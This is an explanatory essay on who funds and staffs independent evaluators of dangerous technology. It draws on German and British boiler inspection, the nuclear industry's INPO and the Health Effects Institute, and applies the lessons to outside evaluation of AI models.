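# Who pays for and staffs the outside bodies that evaluate risks from advanced technology

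## The choice between shared evaluators and in-house teams

An outside evaluator examines a dangerous technology on behalf of people who neither build nor sell it. Somebody has to pay for the work, and the organisations with the most money and knowledge are often the ones being examined.

One of the oldest shared evaluators still operating has its origins in a steam boiler explosion at a brewery in Mannheim, in the German state of Baden, on 28 January 1865. The explosion killed the boiler's attendant and seriously injured four men. Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history, traces the accident to a crack in the boiler's hull, which an inspector could have found in time, but Baden had no inspectors. On 6 January 1866, 22 businessmen founded a society to inspect and insure boilers. This society and its imitators grew into the TÜV bodies (short for *Technischer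 Überwachungsverein*, technical inspection association), which now inspect cars, lifts and fairground rides.

The Mannheim society was a shared evaluator funded by the owners whose boilers it inspected, and few owners wanted it at first. Membership grew only in 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on all boiler operators to join. The society could then afford its first engineer, Carl Isambert. On his first tour he found design faults, wedged safety valves and owners who did not know how to run their boilers safely. A year later he told the members that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. That was his own assessment, given to the people who paid him, but national figures also show that boilers became safer. TÜV Rheinland, one of the successor companies, counts 18 explosions among Germany's 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later,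 so the rate fell by about two thirds. Inspection does not explain the whole fall, because Germany also adopted binding principles for testing boiler materials in 1881 and guidelines for calculating boiler bodies in 1884.

In Prussia, by contrast, a law of 1856 had state building officials examine boilers at regular intervals and charge the owners a fee, according to Poerschke's history of German factory inspection, *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland* (1911). The officials checked only the safety fittings, from outside, while the boiler ran. The law did not provide for internal examinations, which require the owner to shut the boiler down so that the inspector can climb in. In some places owners formed associations to fill this gap. Owners paid for inspection in both states, but the states differed in who chose the inspector and how much he could examine.

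### Two decisions

The owners in Mannheim were developers, which here means anyone who builds or operates the technology. They had to decide whether to test with their own staff or pay outsiders. The governments of Baden and Prussia had to decide whether to rely on someone else's evaluator or build national capability, meaning a state's own means of evaluating the technology.

A developer's choice between in-house and outside evaluators is easy to confuse with a ministry's, because people describe both in the same terms. But an argument about one may not apply to the other. A developer has good reason to hire its own testers because in-house staff know the system best. That reason doesn't carry over to a ministry, whose new recruits know the system no better than any other outsider. Success with one doesn't settle the other either, since a developer may have an excellent safety team and still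 leave the government with only the developer's word to rely on.

Both decisions became urgent in AI in 2026. After a run of security breaches by AI agents, the developers Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies building the most capable models still largely determine what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public hears.

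### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. For AI, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, define it in the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* as an assessment of a model's capabilities, tendencies or behavioural profile. An audit compares a system, or the organisation behind it, with a stated requirement, though *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" for evaluations as well. The paper also divides the work into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different people can carry out each step. A government might, for instance, have private firms collect the evidence but judge it itself.

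*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an essay by Buck of the AI safety group Redwood, similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills differ so much.

Certification goes further than evaluation or audit because the certifier formally assures that a specific product, such as a boiler or one version of an AI model, meets the requirement. UK AISI, the British government's AI evaluation body, has judged that the science is not yet mature enough for this. Independent tests could give a snapshot of a model's capabilities and weaknesses, but they could not confidently assure that it is safe. An AI evaluation therefore gives whoever pays for it less assurance than a certificate such as the inspection sticker on a German number plate.

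### Who can pay and who can do the work

| Payer | How the money reaches the evaluator | What could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The organisation under evaluation chooses an evaluator and pays it directly | The client goes elsewhere |
| Pooled fund | Several contributors pay a separate body, which selects and pays the evaluators | Contributors withdraw |
| Levy | A rule obliges each firm to contribute, for example a share of its revenue or spending | Lawmakers or regulators change the rule |
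| Taxpayer | A government runs a public body or hires evaluators out of its budget | A new government or a tighter budget |
| Insurer | The insurer inspects what it covers and recovers the cost through premiums | Inspection costs more than it saves in claims |
| Charity | A donor makes grants | The donor loses interest |

Real arrangements mix funding models. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a pooled fund with a levy-style contribution formula. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund, not the company, would choose the assessor. Stein and colleagues want a mix of public budget and industry fees.

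An insurer looks like the most attractive payer, since it loses money when an inspection is bad. HSB, an American boiler insurer, says that its standards quickly became manufacturers' specifications for designing and building boilers. But Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, found that British steam users often insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get a cheap inspection, and that the insurer, with so little at stake, sometimes did not bother to inspect. The insurer's incentive therefore depends on how much it would have to pay out. Koivula and Tlaie concede a further problem with insuring AI, which is that the losses could be systemic and global, unlike the local accidents that motor insurers cover.

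An evaluator can employ people permanently, borrow them from another employer on secondment or hire them for a task. Permanent staff build up knowledge but must be paid between jobs. Secondees bring current experience, then return to an employer that may have an interest in the findings. Contractors supply rare skills, but only until the contract ends. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, see joint work between government institutes and contracted experts as a way to combine specialist skill with access to classified information, though it requires more coordination.

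Outside evaluators may have to learn from the industry they evaluate, whatever their contracts say. After Baden ordered the inspection of motor cars in 1906, the Mannheim society sent twelve of its boiler engineers to the car manufacturer Benz & Cie. to learn about the vehicles.

### Dependence

Payment is the obvious source of bias. An evaluator that needs a developer's next contract has a reason to go easy on it, and so does one whose staff hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that many of the people expert enough to judge frontier AI models own shares in the companies that build them. It proposes remedies from finance and information security: public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods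 for staff who move between auditor and client, and limits on what else the auditor may sell.

None of this is a reason to prefer in-house testing, since a developer's employees depend on it more than any contractor does. The better reply is that removing industry money leaves other kinds of dependence in place. RAND keeps its AI evaluation centres financially independent of industry to protect its standing with policymakers, but any evaluator that wants to look inside an unreleased model needs the developer's permission. When a commenter told Buck that an assessor who speaks out may lose its access, he agreed that the tension was concerning and said that Redwood could survive losing access.

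The payer may also want the truth. A boiler owner who ignored a bad report risked his own factory. Boilers are a poor analogy for AI in this respect, although Koivula and Tlaie base their case on them. If an AI model helped somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims would be strangers to the developer. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found that public bodies were more involved where the potential harm to third parties was greater, where the information was more sensitive and where claims were costly to verify. They did not measure whether public involvement made those regimes more effective.

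### Durability

An evaluator's main assets are experienced people and accumulated records, and it can lose both if there is a gap in funding. Koivula and Tlaie consider charitable money too unpredictable to sustain AI evaluation. Public money has the same weakness if it comes from a single source. Thurnherr and colleagues fear that a state institute could become a "single point of failure" when budgets shrink, and they prefer several evaluators with several funders.

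But an evaluator with a secure income has a reason to oppose changes that threaten it. William Fairbairn, the engineer who set up Britain's first general boiler inspection association in Manchester in 1855, said openly that it should remove "any pretence for Government inspection". When a bill for state inspection came before Parliament in 1869, the private inspection and insurance bodies lobbied MPs against it. The bill died without a debate, and Bartrip thinks the lobbying was probably why. A parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee, then took up the question and rejected compulsory inspection of any kind.

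In AI, the opposite suspicion arises because evaluators stand to gain if governments make testing compulsory. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, expects opponents to exploit this and suggests that organisations selling evaluations should stay out of the debate over where the law should require them.

### Friction

The strongest arguments for a developer's own team are that its members know the system, can test it at any stage of development, and can act at once on what they find, without sharing secrets outside the company. Outsiders need time, explanations and access. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the British government in 1869 that official inspection would be expensive and inconvenient, and that the rules would "severely interfere with progressive improvements" in boilers. His company sold an alternative to official inspection, but he may still have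 been right about the cost.

However, a shared evaluator can use one set of tests on many firms' products, while separate teams would each have to build their own. It can also apply what it learns at one firm to others. Isambert carried what he learned in one boiler house to the next, and he had far fewer complaints to make on his second tour. This benefit is limited when firms are rivals because, as Buck points out, the easier an assessor makes it to compare developers, the more each developer stands to lose by sharing private information.

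Some friction is unavoidable in a thorough evaluation. Prussia's officials never stopped a boiler, so they never saw inside one. Kalkar and colleagues report that AI developers have restricted what outside evaluators may see and given them very little time. These limits save the developer some trouble but leave everyone else with weaker findings.

### Time to build

This argument bears mainly on governments, which would still be recruiting during the emergency if they started hiring only after an accident. The Mannheim society took 33 months after its founding to hire its first engineer, even though the technology it dealt with was already decades old. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly by their own account, that a public body overseeing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees.

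The opposing argument is that the state can buy the expertise it lacks. When a serious harm may be near and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would assign the work to whoever can develop one fastest. They would also divide the work by subject. Government institutes should themselves develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because this may require classified information and deep access to the model. The government could fund several outside groups to develop tests of whether a model helps people use information that is already public. This division seems sensible, but the government would still need some expertise of its own, because someone in the public sector has to be able to tell a good test from a bad one, and training that person takes time too.

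### Five questions for every case

How much weight each argument deserves depends on the details of the arrangement, and five questions bring out most of those details. Fairbairn's association in Manchester is a convenient test case because, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*, the boiler operators of Baden followed an English model of this sort.

1. Who pays? In Manchester the members did: £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler.
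2. Who chooses the evaluator? A firm could join or stay away. Of 635 invited, 271 had enrolled when the association started work.
3. Who employs the staff? The association employed the inspectors, but its rules confined them to advice and left all responsibility with the member.
4. Who controls publication? The inspector's report went into the association's files, with a copy to the member. A warning about a dangerous boiler need go no further than its owner.
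5. What could end the money? Competition nearly did. From 1859 insurance companies offered inspection and cover together, and the association lost business to them. In 1864 it gave way and accepted financial liability for the boilers it had inspected, a step that its committee had opposed on the ground that insurance makes people careless.

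## Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the American utilities that ran or were building nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), now based in Atlanta. INPO is a self-regulatory organisation whose members pay for it, sit on its board and submit to its evaluations, much as the boiler owners of Mannheim and Manchester did. Unlike those owners, INPO's members also answer to a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects their plants.

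The idea for INPO came partly from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman. The commission wanted strict federal standards but doubted that obeying them would guarantee safety, so it told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". When INPO's first president, Admiral E. P. Wilkinson, briefed the NRC on the new body, he brought utility executives from his board.

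### Why operators police each other

A utility in Illinois gains nothing directly from a well-run reactor in Georgia, but it could lose its business if that reactor melted down, because frightened voters may not distinguish between operators. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, gives the example of Fukushima. The 2011 accident in Japan halted a nuclear revival that many had expected in the United States, and it spurred Germany to abandon nuclear power. This hurt American and German reactor owners, although they had no part in the accident.

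In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees traced much of the institute's influence to pressure among chief executives who knew that the worst of them could ruin the rest. By this shared-fate argument, competitors pay for tough evaluation because each wants the others to face it and accepts the same treatment in return.

### Money and staff

INPO bases each member's dues on how many sites and reactors it has. The board, which consists of INPO's chief executive and the heads of member companies, approves the dues every year. INPO has described its finances twice in submissions under an international safety treaty, first in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and then in a chapter, written in January 2025, of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

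| | 2007 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | 27 | 22 |
| Operating budget | $81.6 million | about $110 million |
| Permanent staff | about 300 | about 305 |
| Total including staff on loan | about 360 | about 375 |
| Utility employees lent for short visits | more than 600 (in 2006) | about 650 (estimate) |

The tax filings in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations* give slightly different totals. In 2024 INPO took in $118.4 million, including $112.3 million in contributions, and spent $113.1 million. If American utilities paid all the contributions, they paid an average of about $1.2 million for each of the country's 95 reactors. INPO's annual income stayed between $103 million and $119 million from 2013 to 2024, although inflation means that the same sum now buys less. It ran deficits totalling $32 million in 2022 and 2023 but still had net assets of $79 million at the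 end of 2024.

Dues of this kind weaken the usual link between payment and verdict. A utility pays INPO the same whatever grade its plant gets, and it can't switch to a more lenient evaluator because there isn't one. But INPO still depends on its members as a group. Their chief executives elect its president, who earned $7.6 million in 2024, and they could cut the budget if they found him too strict. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders reviews INPO's work but has no power over it. Devanney, a blogger who is critical of nuclear regulation in general, thinks the big utilities control INPO in practice.

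About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from utilities, usually for 18 to 24 months. They bring recent experience of running a plant and return with what they have learned about other plants. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive vice-president, puts the latest headcount at 300 staff and about 60 people on loan. INPO also lends staff to utilities. Place himself once managed nuclear operations at Xcel Energy while on loan from INPO, and the tax filings list several "reverse loan" employees.

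Companies separately lend INPO about 650 employees for short visits. A control-room supervisor from one company may join INPO's own evaluators in observing control-room crews at another. These peer evaluators give INPO far more current expertise than its 300 permanent staff could alone. The arrangement also tempts them to be lenient, since the people they observe may come to evaluate the visitors' own plants a year or two later. Having permanent staff lead the work should reduce that temptation, as should the shared-fate argument if the visitors believe it.

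### An evaluation, from first data to insurance premium

INPO visits each American plant about every two years, alternating full peer reviews with lighter visits. It carries out the full reviews under the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which operators worldwide founded after the Chernobyl accident. A full review takes 18 to 25 experts. A lighter visit may need only four people, including one from the host plant, but INPO uses a larger team when the plant's record is worrying.

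INPO's evaluation of a plant begins long before the team arrives. One INPO specialist follows about six stations through the data they send in, looking for early signs of decline. Before the visit, evaluators also watch the plant at a busy time, such as a refuelling shutdown. During the visit, they put operating crews through simulated emergencies and look at areas such as maintenance, radiological protection and training. In a full review they also talk to managers, because the team judges leadership and safety culture as well as equipment. The team measures the plant against written objectives that INPO develops with the industry and that often go beyond federal rules.

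If the team finds a serious enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement" with the causes. The utility has to reply with specific corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked.

INPO also grades each plant as a whole from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The grade began with the chief executives' workshop of 1983, for which INPO prepared a set of indicators on every station, including a judgement of its overall performance. The board then decided that INPO should make such a judgement after each evaluation and share it privately with the company's chief executive. INPO began using numbers for the grades later. By 2007 it had not given a 5 for more than a decade.

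The chief executive hears the result in person at an exit meeting. There the team can also share impressions that it could not prove in a formal report, such as a sense that a plant's managers have become complacent. This is unusual, and valuable if the impressions are right, because few auditors would put a hunch in writing and a plant manager who received one might well not pass it on.

The grade from an INPO evaluation influences what the member pays for insurance. INPO's members also belong to a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and have instructed INPO to let it see their evaluation reports. The insurer checks them for anything that affects whether it can insure a plant. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, so a large claim by one utility is paid from funds they all provided. That gives the insurer much more reason to care about inspection than the British steam insurers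 had with their £100 policies.

If a member ignores INPO, INPO's president can go to the member's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can call the company before INPO's own board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the member, which would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend anyone. This may mean that the threat is strong, or that the members would be reluctant to carry it out.

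### Peach Bottom

The best test of whether INPO could act against a company that paid for it came in the 1980s at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. According to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, an INPO study of December 1985 concluded that the company's performance was still declining. Evaluators counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, and found operators reading unauthorised material. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman, J. Lee Everett, that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". Pate feared that poor control of radiation could spread contamination beyond the site, and told Everett that nothing would improve without a personal acknowledgement from Everett himself.

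Pate sent this harsh criticism to the top executive of a paying member, but he did not get what he wanted. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a string of errors by licensed operators, and a senior NRC official also wrote to Everett. On 31 March 1987, fourteen months after Pate's letter, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. Control-room operators had repeatedly been caught sleeping on the job, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that September. The same month, the NRC's chairman told company officials that the plant would not restart any time soon.

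INPO kept pressing the company after the shutdown. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" (Three Mile Island Alert, *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*). The Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* set out changes in leadership and station culture, and in it Everett told employees that cultural change "must start at the very top". By then INPO was dealing with the company's board as well as with Everett. Members of a special committee of the board visited INPO in Atlanta on 16 December 1987, and INPO sent the committee's chairman a letter marked private and confidential on 11 January (INPO, 1988). The letter reviewed the history of the trouble and identified serious problems in the corporate organisation as well as at the plant.

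Everett was no longer chairman when the company reported to the NRC on its efforts to prepare Peach Bottom to restart. Joseph Paquette was by then chairman and chief executive, and he brought with him Corbin McNeill, an executive vice-president for nuclear operations.

INPO depended on its members' dues, but it still confronted one of them early and bluntly, and went over the chairman's head when he failed to fix the problem. Its weakness was that it had no power to stop the reactors, which ran for more than a year after its president had warned of contamination off the site, until the regulator closed them. It is also hard to say how much INPO contributed to the change in leadership, because by 1988 the company also faced an idle plant and a public rebuke from the NRC.

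### Have the plants become safer?

American nuclear plants run better than they did in the early 1980s. By INPO's account, the typical plant at that time produced 63% of its maximum output over the year and had six automatic emergency shutdowns. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, most had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and radiation doses and accidents among workers had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. At the end of 2024, a closely related measure of output was above 93%.

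These figures come from INPO, but an outside study, the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), also found that most performance indicators had improved significantly over the preceding years. The exception was output, which had hardly risen after a decade of INPO evaluations. American plants averaged 65% of capacity in 1988, 63% in 1989 and 68% in 1990. If INPO deserves credit for the later rise in output, its evaluations took a long time to have that effect.

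Camacho also reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is the most direct evidence in INPO's favour, but the researchers had to rely on a model because there were no American plants outside INPO to compare. Every company that operates or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since the beginning.

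INPO's share of the credit is uncertain, mainly because the NRC inspected the same plants over the same decades and its requirements were compulsory. The utilities also had a financial motive to avoid emergency shutdowns, whether or not anyone was grading their plants. According to Place, recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million.

INPO also missed some problems. In 2002, after it had been evaluating plants for two decades, the industry learned of severe degradation of the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture and called the event a defining moment for the industry. It made every American station study the case and assess its own respect for nuclear safety.

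There is some evidence that INPO has stricter standards than the government. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the regulator's top category for 2025. In January 2026, just under 70% of the stations that INPO follows qualified for its lowest level of attention, and INPO hoped to reach 90% by 2030. The comparison is rough, since INPO counts stations rather than reactors and may include some abroad. But INPO's scale seems more useful for showing operators what to improve, because a scale that puts nearly everybody at the top gives them little guidance.

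### Secrecy and candour

INPO does not publish its evaluations. Members must keep the reports inside their own companies, and they avoid bringing INPO documents into lawsuits. INPO argues that its evaluators depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who will talk frankly only if they trust INPO to use the information privately and constructively. If outsiders misused the reports, INPO expects it would hear less and write more cautiously.

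The defence is plausible. An operator is more likely to tell a visiting peer that his crew skips a check than to tell a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer. Pate's letter to Everett also reads as if it was not written for the public.

The people who live near a plant have the most to lose from an accident, but they never see the plant's INPO grade. Researchers also can't check INPO's claims about its own success against its grades and reports. If one bad plant can turn the public against all of them, as the shared-fate argument holds, the members have a strong reason to fix it and an equally strong reason to keep outsiders from hearing about it. INPO's rules serve both aims, and an outsider can't tell which matters more in a particular case.

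INPO shares some information with outsiders. The insurer sees the reports. The NRC receives some of the operating data and may watch evaluations if the member agrees. In 2007 it could also ask to read results at the plant, and INPO encouraged stations to allow this. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it must make sure that the NRC is told. These arrangements partly answer the objection because they give the information to people who can act on it, though the public has to trust those people to do so.

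INPO accepts more outside control where its work substitutes for regulation. It evaluates the training programmes that plants must have under an NRC rule, but the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. At least three of the five members of each accrediting panel must come from outside the nuclear utilities, whereas INPO's own board has no such majority.

### The conditions for success, and the pressure on them since 2025

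INPO has had favourable conditions. It oversees 22 companies, few enough for their chief executives to know one another. For most of its history, these companies had little reason to hide good ideas from each other because utilities usually sold electricity in separate territories. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, some now compete but still share safety information. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant and an insurer that could charge more for a plant with a bad grade. Anyone who wants AI developers to fund a similar standards body would have to find substitutes for most of these conditions.

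Nuclear start-ups are now making the first two conditions harder to maintain. Dozens of firms, many founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. In April 2026 Camacho found that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors to have joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee small commercial reactors. These firms also have designs to protect, and Place told Gallier that INPO was drawing up the non-disclosure agreements it needed to talk to some of them.

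The start-ups have a case, because INPO developed around large conventional reactors and some of its demands may make little sense for a very small one. Devanney adds that a monopoly run by established utilities is unlikely to welcome new competition, and calls INPO a "bloated, paperwork obsessed apparat". But the shared-fate argument applies to the start-ups too. An accident at a start-up's first reactor would hurt every utility in the country, including those that have paid for INPO since 1979. A firm that stays outside INPO benefits from the industry's good reputation without submitting to the evaluations that help maintain it.

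TerraPower has become the first advanced reactor company to join INPO, according to Nuclear NewsWire's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, and Oklo has said it hopes to enter the supplier programme. The need for insurance may lead other newcomers to join, since insurers use INPO's practices as a guide when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, but a firm that has only a design doesn't need that cover yet.

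In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, one of which directed the regulator, the NRC, to revise its oversight of reactors and "reduce unnecessary burdens". NRC staff have since asked the commissioners to approve changes that would concentrate inspectors' time on the matters most important to safety. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended a plan for fewer inspections by pointing to the strength of the industry's safety culture, and he describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Before he joined the commission, Nieh was an executive at the utility Southern Nuclear, on loan to INPO from June 2024.

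Place said in January 2026 that the orders had not changed INPO's direction and had probably made its work more important. That is true if INPO can take over the oversight that the NRC gives up. But INPO has always worked alongside a strong regulator, and the NRC, not INPO, shut down the reactors at Peach Bottom.

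## Vehicle emissions: the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a non-profit organisation in Boston. Its two main funders are the vehicle industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates exhaust emissions, and their interests are often opposed. INPO, by contrast, gets nearly all its money from the companies it evaluates. HEI funds research, mostly at universities, into how air pollution affects health. It has about 25 staff and consultants, and it does not test vehicles or grade companies.

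### Why carmakers and their regulator share the bill

From 1977 the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test how their emissions affect health. Each company had to produce evidence about its own products for a regulator it was on poor terms with. Slides in *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, from the Health Effects Institute (HEI), describe the result as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives discussed alternatives in 1978 and 1979, and HEI opened in 1980. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, was its first chairman and served until 2001.

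Joint funding by carmakers and the EPA makes it hard for either to dismiss a study's findings as the other side's science. Without it, carmakers could say that an EPA study finding diesel exhaust harmful was an excuse to regulate, and people outside the industry would have little reason to believe a carmaker's study that found it harmless. The arrangement works only as long as the two funders would like different answers.

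HEI produced little at first. In 1986, GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that HEI had completed four of 49 research projects. By 2011, HEI had funded more than 250 studies in North America, Europe and Asia, according to Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011).

### From the sponsors' money to a published study

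The EPA says it provides half of the core funds of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The other half comes from vehicle and engine makers, which numbered 24 in 1986 and 19 in 2025. HEI's annual report for 2025 lists industry contributions of $5.25 million, but not how much each company gave or how the shares are set. If the 19 companies paid all of it, the average was about $276,000, a very small amount for a company the size of Toyota. Tesla is not on the list of sponsors. Its cars have no exhaust, but HEI also studies other particles from traffic, such as those from tyres and brakes.

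Neither funder has an employee on HEI's board. The chairman in 2025 was Richard Meserve, a lawyer who once chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and most of the other members came from universities and public health.

HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, reproduces the EPA's description of how HEI chooses its studies. Every five years HEI writes a research plan after consulting the EPA, the companies and others. About once a year it invites applications on topics from the plan. Outside scientists assess the applications, then HEI's research committee selects a few, usually four to eight. The board approves the selection after checking how the committee made it. The committee also oversees the studies.

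When a team finishes a study, a separate review committee organises the peer review of its report and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. In 2025 the research committee had eleven members and the review committee had nine. All worked at universities, and nobody sat on both committees.

The separation matters because people who chose a study and watched the team spend the money have a reason to excuse a disappointing result. The reviewers have no such history with the study. They aren't complete outsiders, though, since they also work for HEI and come from the same research field as its grant applicants.

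HEI publishes a report on every study it funds, together with the review committee's commentary. INPO does the opposite, but publishing is easier for HEI because its findings about traffic fumes embarrass the whole industry slightly rather than any particular company. Its researchers also don't need to see unreleased engines or talk to nervous employees. Because it doesn't investigate individual companies, HEI is not set up to catch one that cheats. It was not HEI's job to expose Volkswagen, whose American arm is now a sponsor, for fitting diesel cars with software that defeated emissions tests. A pooled fund for AI assessments would have to examine particular companies' models, so it would face the difficulties HEI avoids.

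### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known work was a check on other researchers' findings. In 1993 Harvard researchers published the Six Cities study, which had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. Two years later, a study of more than half a million adults, using American Cancer Society data, found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted areas. Both research teams attributed the higher death rates to fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs.

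These results became the scientific basis for the air pollution standards the EPA set in 1997. Lawmakers and industry groups questioned whether the studies were reliable, and critics demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they could not publish the medical records. Harvard and the American Cancer Society instead asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis, and agreed to open their data to analysts HEI would choose.

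HEI held a competition and selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the original calculations. Its estimates were 28% for the Six Cities study and 18% for the Cancer Society study, almost the same as before. Next it tried other statistical models and added factors that the first researchers had left out. The link between fine particles and deaths remained, but it was stronger among people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with higher mortality, so fine particles may not have been the only cause.

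HEI published the report in 2000 and now describes it as a landmark that confirmed the original findings and strengthened the science behind the standards. HEI is praising its own work, but the reanalysis was a hard test because a team with no stake in the original results had access to the data and every opportunity to find a serious mistake.

The EPA could now defend its standards with a check that carmakers had helped to pay for, but the reanalysis did not satisfy everyone in industry or Congress. The American Trucking Associations had already sued over the standards, and in 2001 the Supreme Court decided the case on questions of law without ruling on the epidemiology. As late as 2013, a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the underlying data. The reanalysis showed that the original calculations were sound, but some critics wanted to examine the data themselves. Joint funding also puts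 no pressure on companies that are not among the funders.

### Who chooses the questions

HEI's sponsors may be able to influence which topics it studies, even if they cannot change the findings. According to the grant description on HigherGov, HEI funds research on needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors". A carmaker could therefore prevent a study of brake dust by persuading HEI that another topic is more urgent.

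HEI's procedures partly limit its sponsors' influence. According to its *New Report on Air Quality Trends* page, HEI consulted scientists, the EPA and industry on its plan for 2020 to 2025. The sponsors suggest topics, but the research committee picks the studies. A topic that suits one main sponsor may annoy the other, which should keep either from steering the plan alone.

HEI's record suggests that its sponsors have not kept it from studying awkward subjects. In 2010 its review of research on traffic pollution reported strong evidence that exposure makes children's asthma worse. A study it published in 2025 found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while local measures against congestion had done little. The finding on tailpipe limits is unwelcome for a carmaker that wants looser ones. HEI is also paying for research on the effects of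 zero-emission truck rules in southern California.

The weakness of this defence is that a list of published studies can't show which questions were never included in HEI's plans. To find those, somebody would have to compare the plans with priorities set by scientists who had not spoken to the sponsors.

The balance between the sponsors is also less reliable than it was when HEI began. HEI's newest federal grant carries three of the EPA's official goals. One is clean air, land and water, but the others are "Restore American Energy Dominance" and "Protecting and Bringing Back American Auto Jobs". *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency planned to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. If the regulator and the carmakers both want lighter rules,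 neither has much reason to ask for research that would support stricter ones.

### The EPA's money in 2025 and 2026

The EPA announced a five-year award of $25 million to the institute in 2011 and gave the same amount for 2015 to 2020 (though inflation reduced what it could buy), according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The EPA's *Health Effect Institute (HEI)* grant record lists a third grant of $25 million, which ran from April 2020 until 31 March 2025.

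The next grant did not start until 1 September 2025, five months later. It is worth $15 million over five years, so the annual average fell from $5 million to $3 million. The old grant came through the EPA's Office of Research and Development, which the agency broke up in 2025, as E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reported. The new one comes from the Office of Air and Radiation, which is also responsible for the agency's air pollution rules.

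HEI's accounts for the year to June 2025 include the first three months of the gap.

| Year to 30 June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA core grant | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Total income, including other sources | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |
| Total spending | $15.15 million | $15.74 million |
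| Net assets at year end | $8.37 million | $5.88 million |

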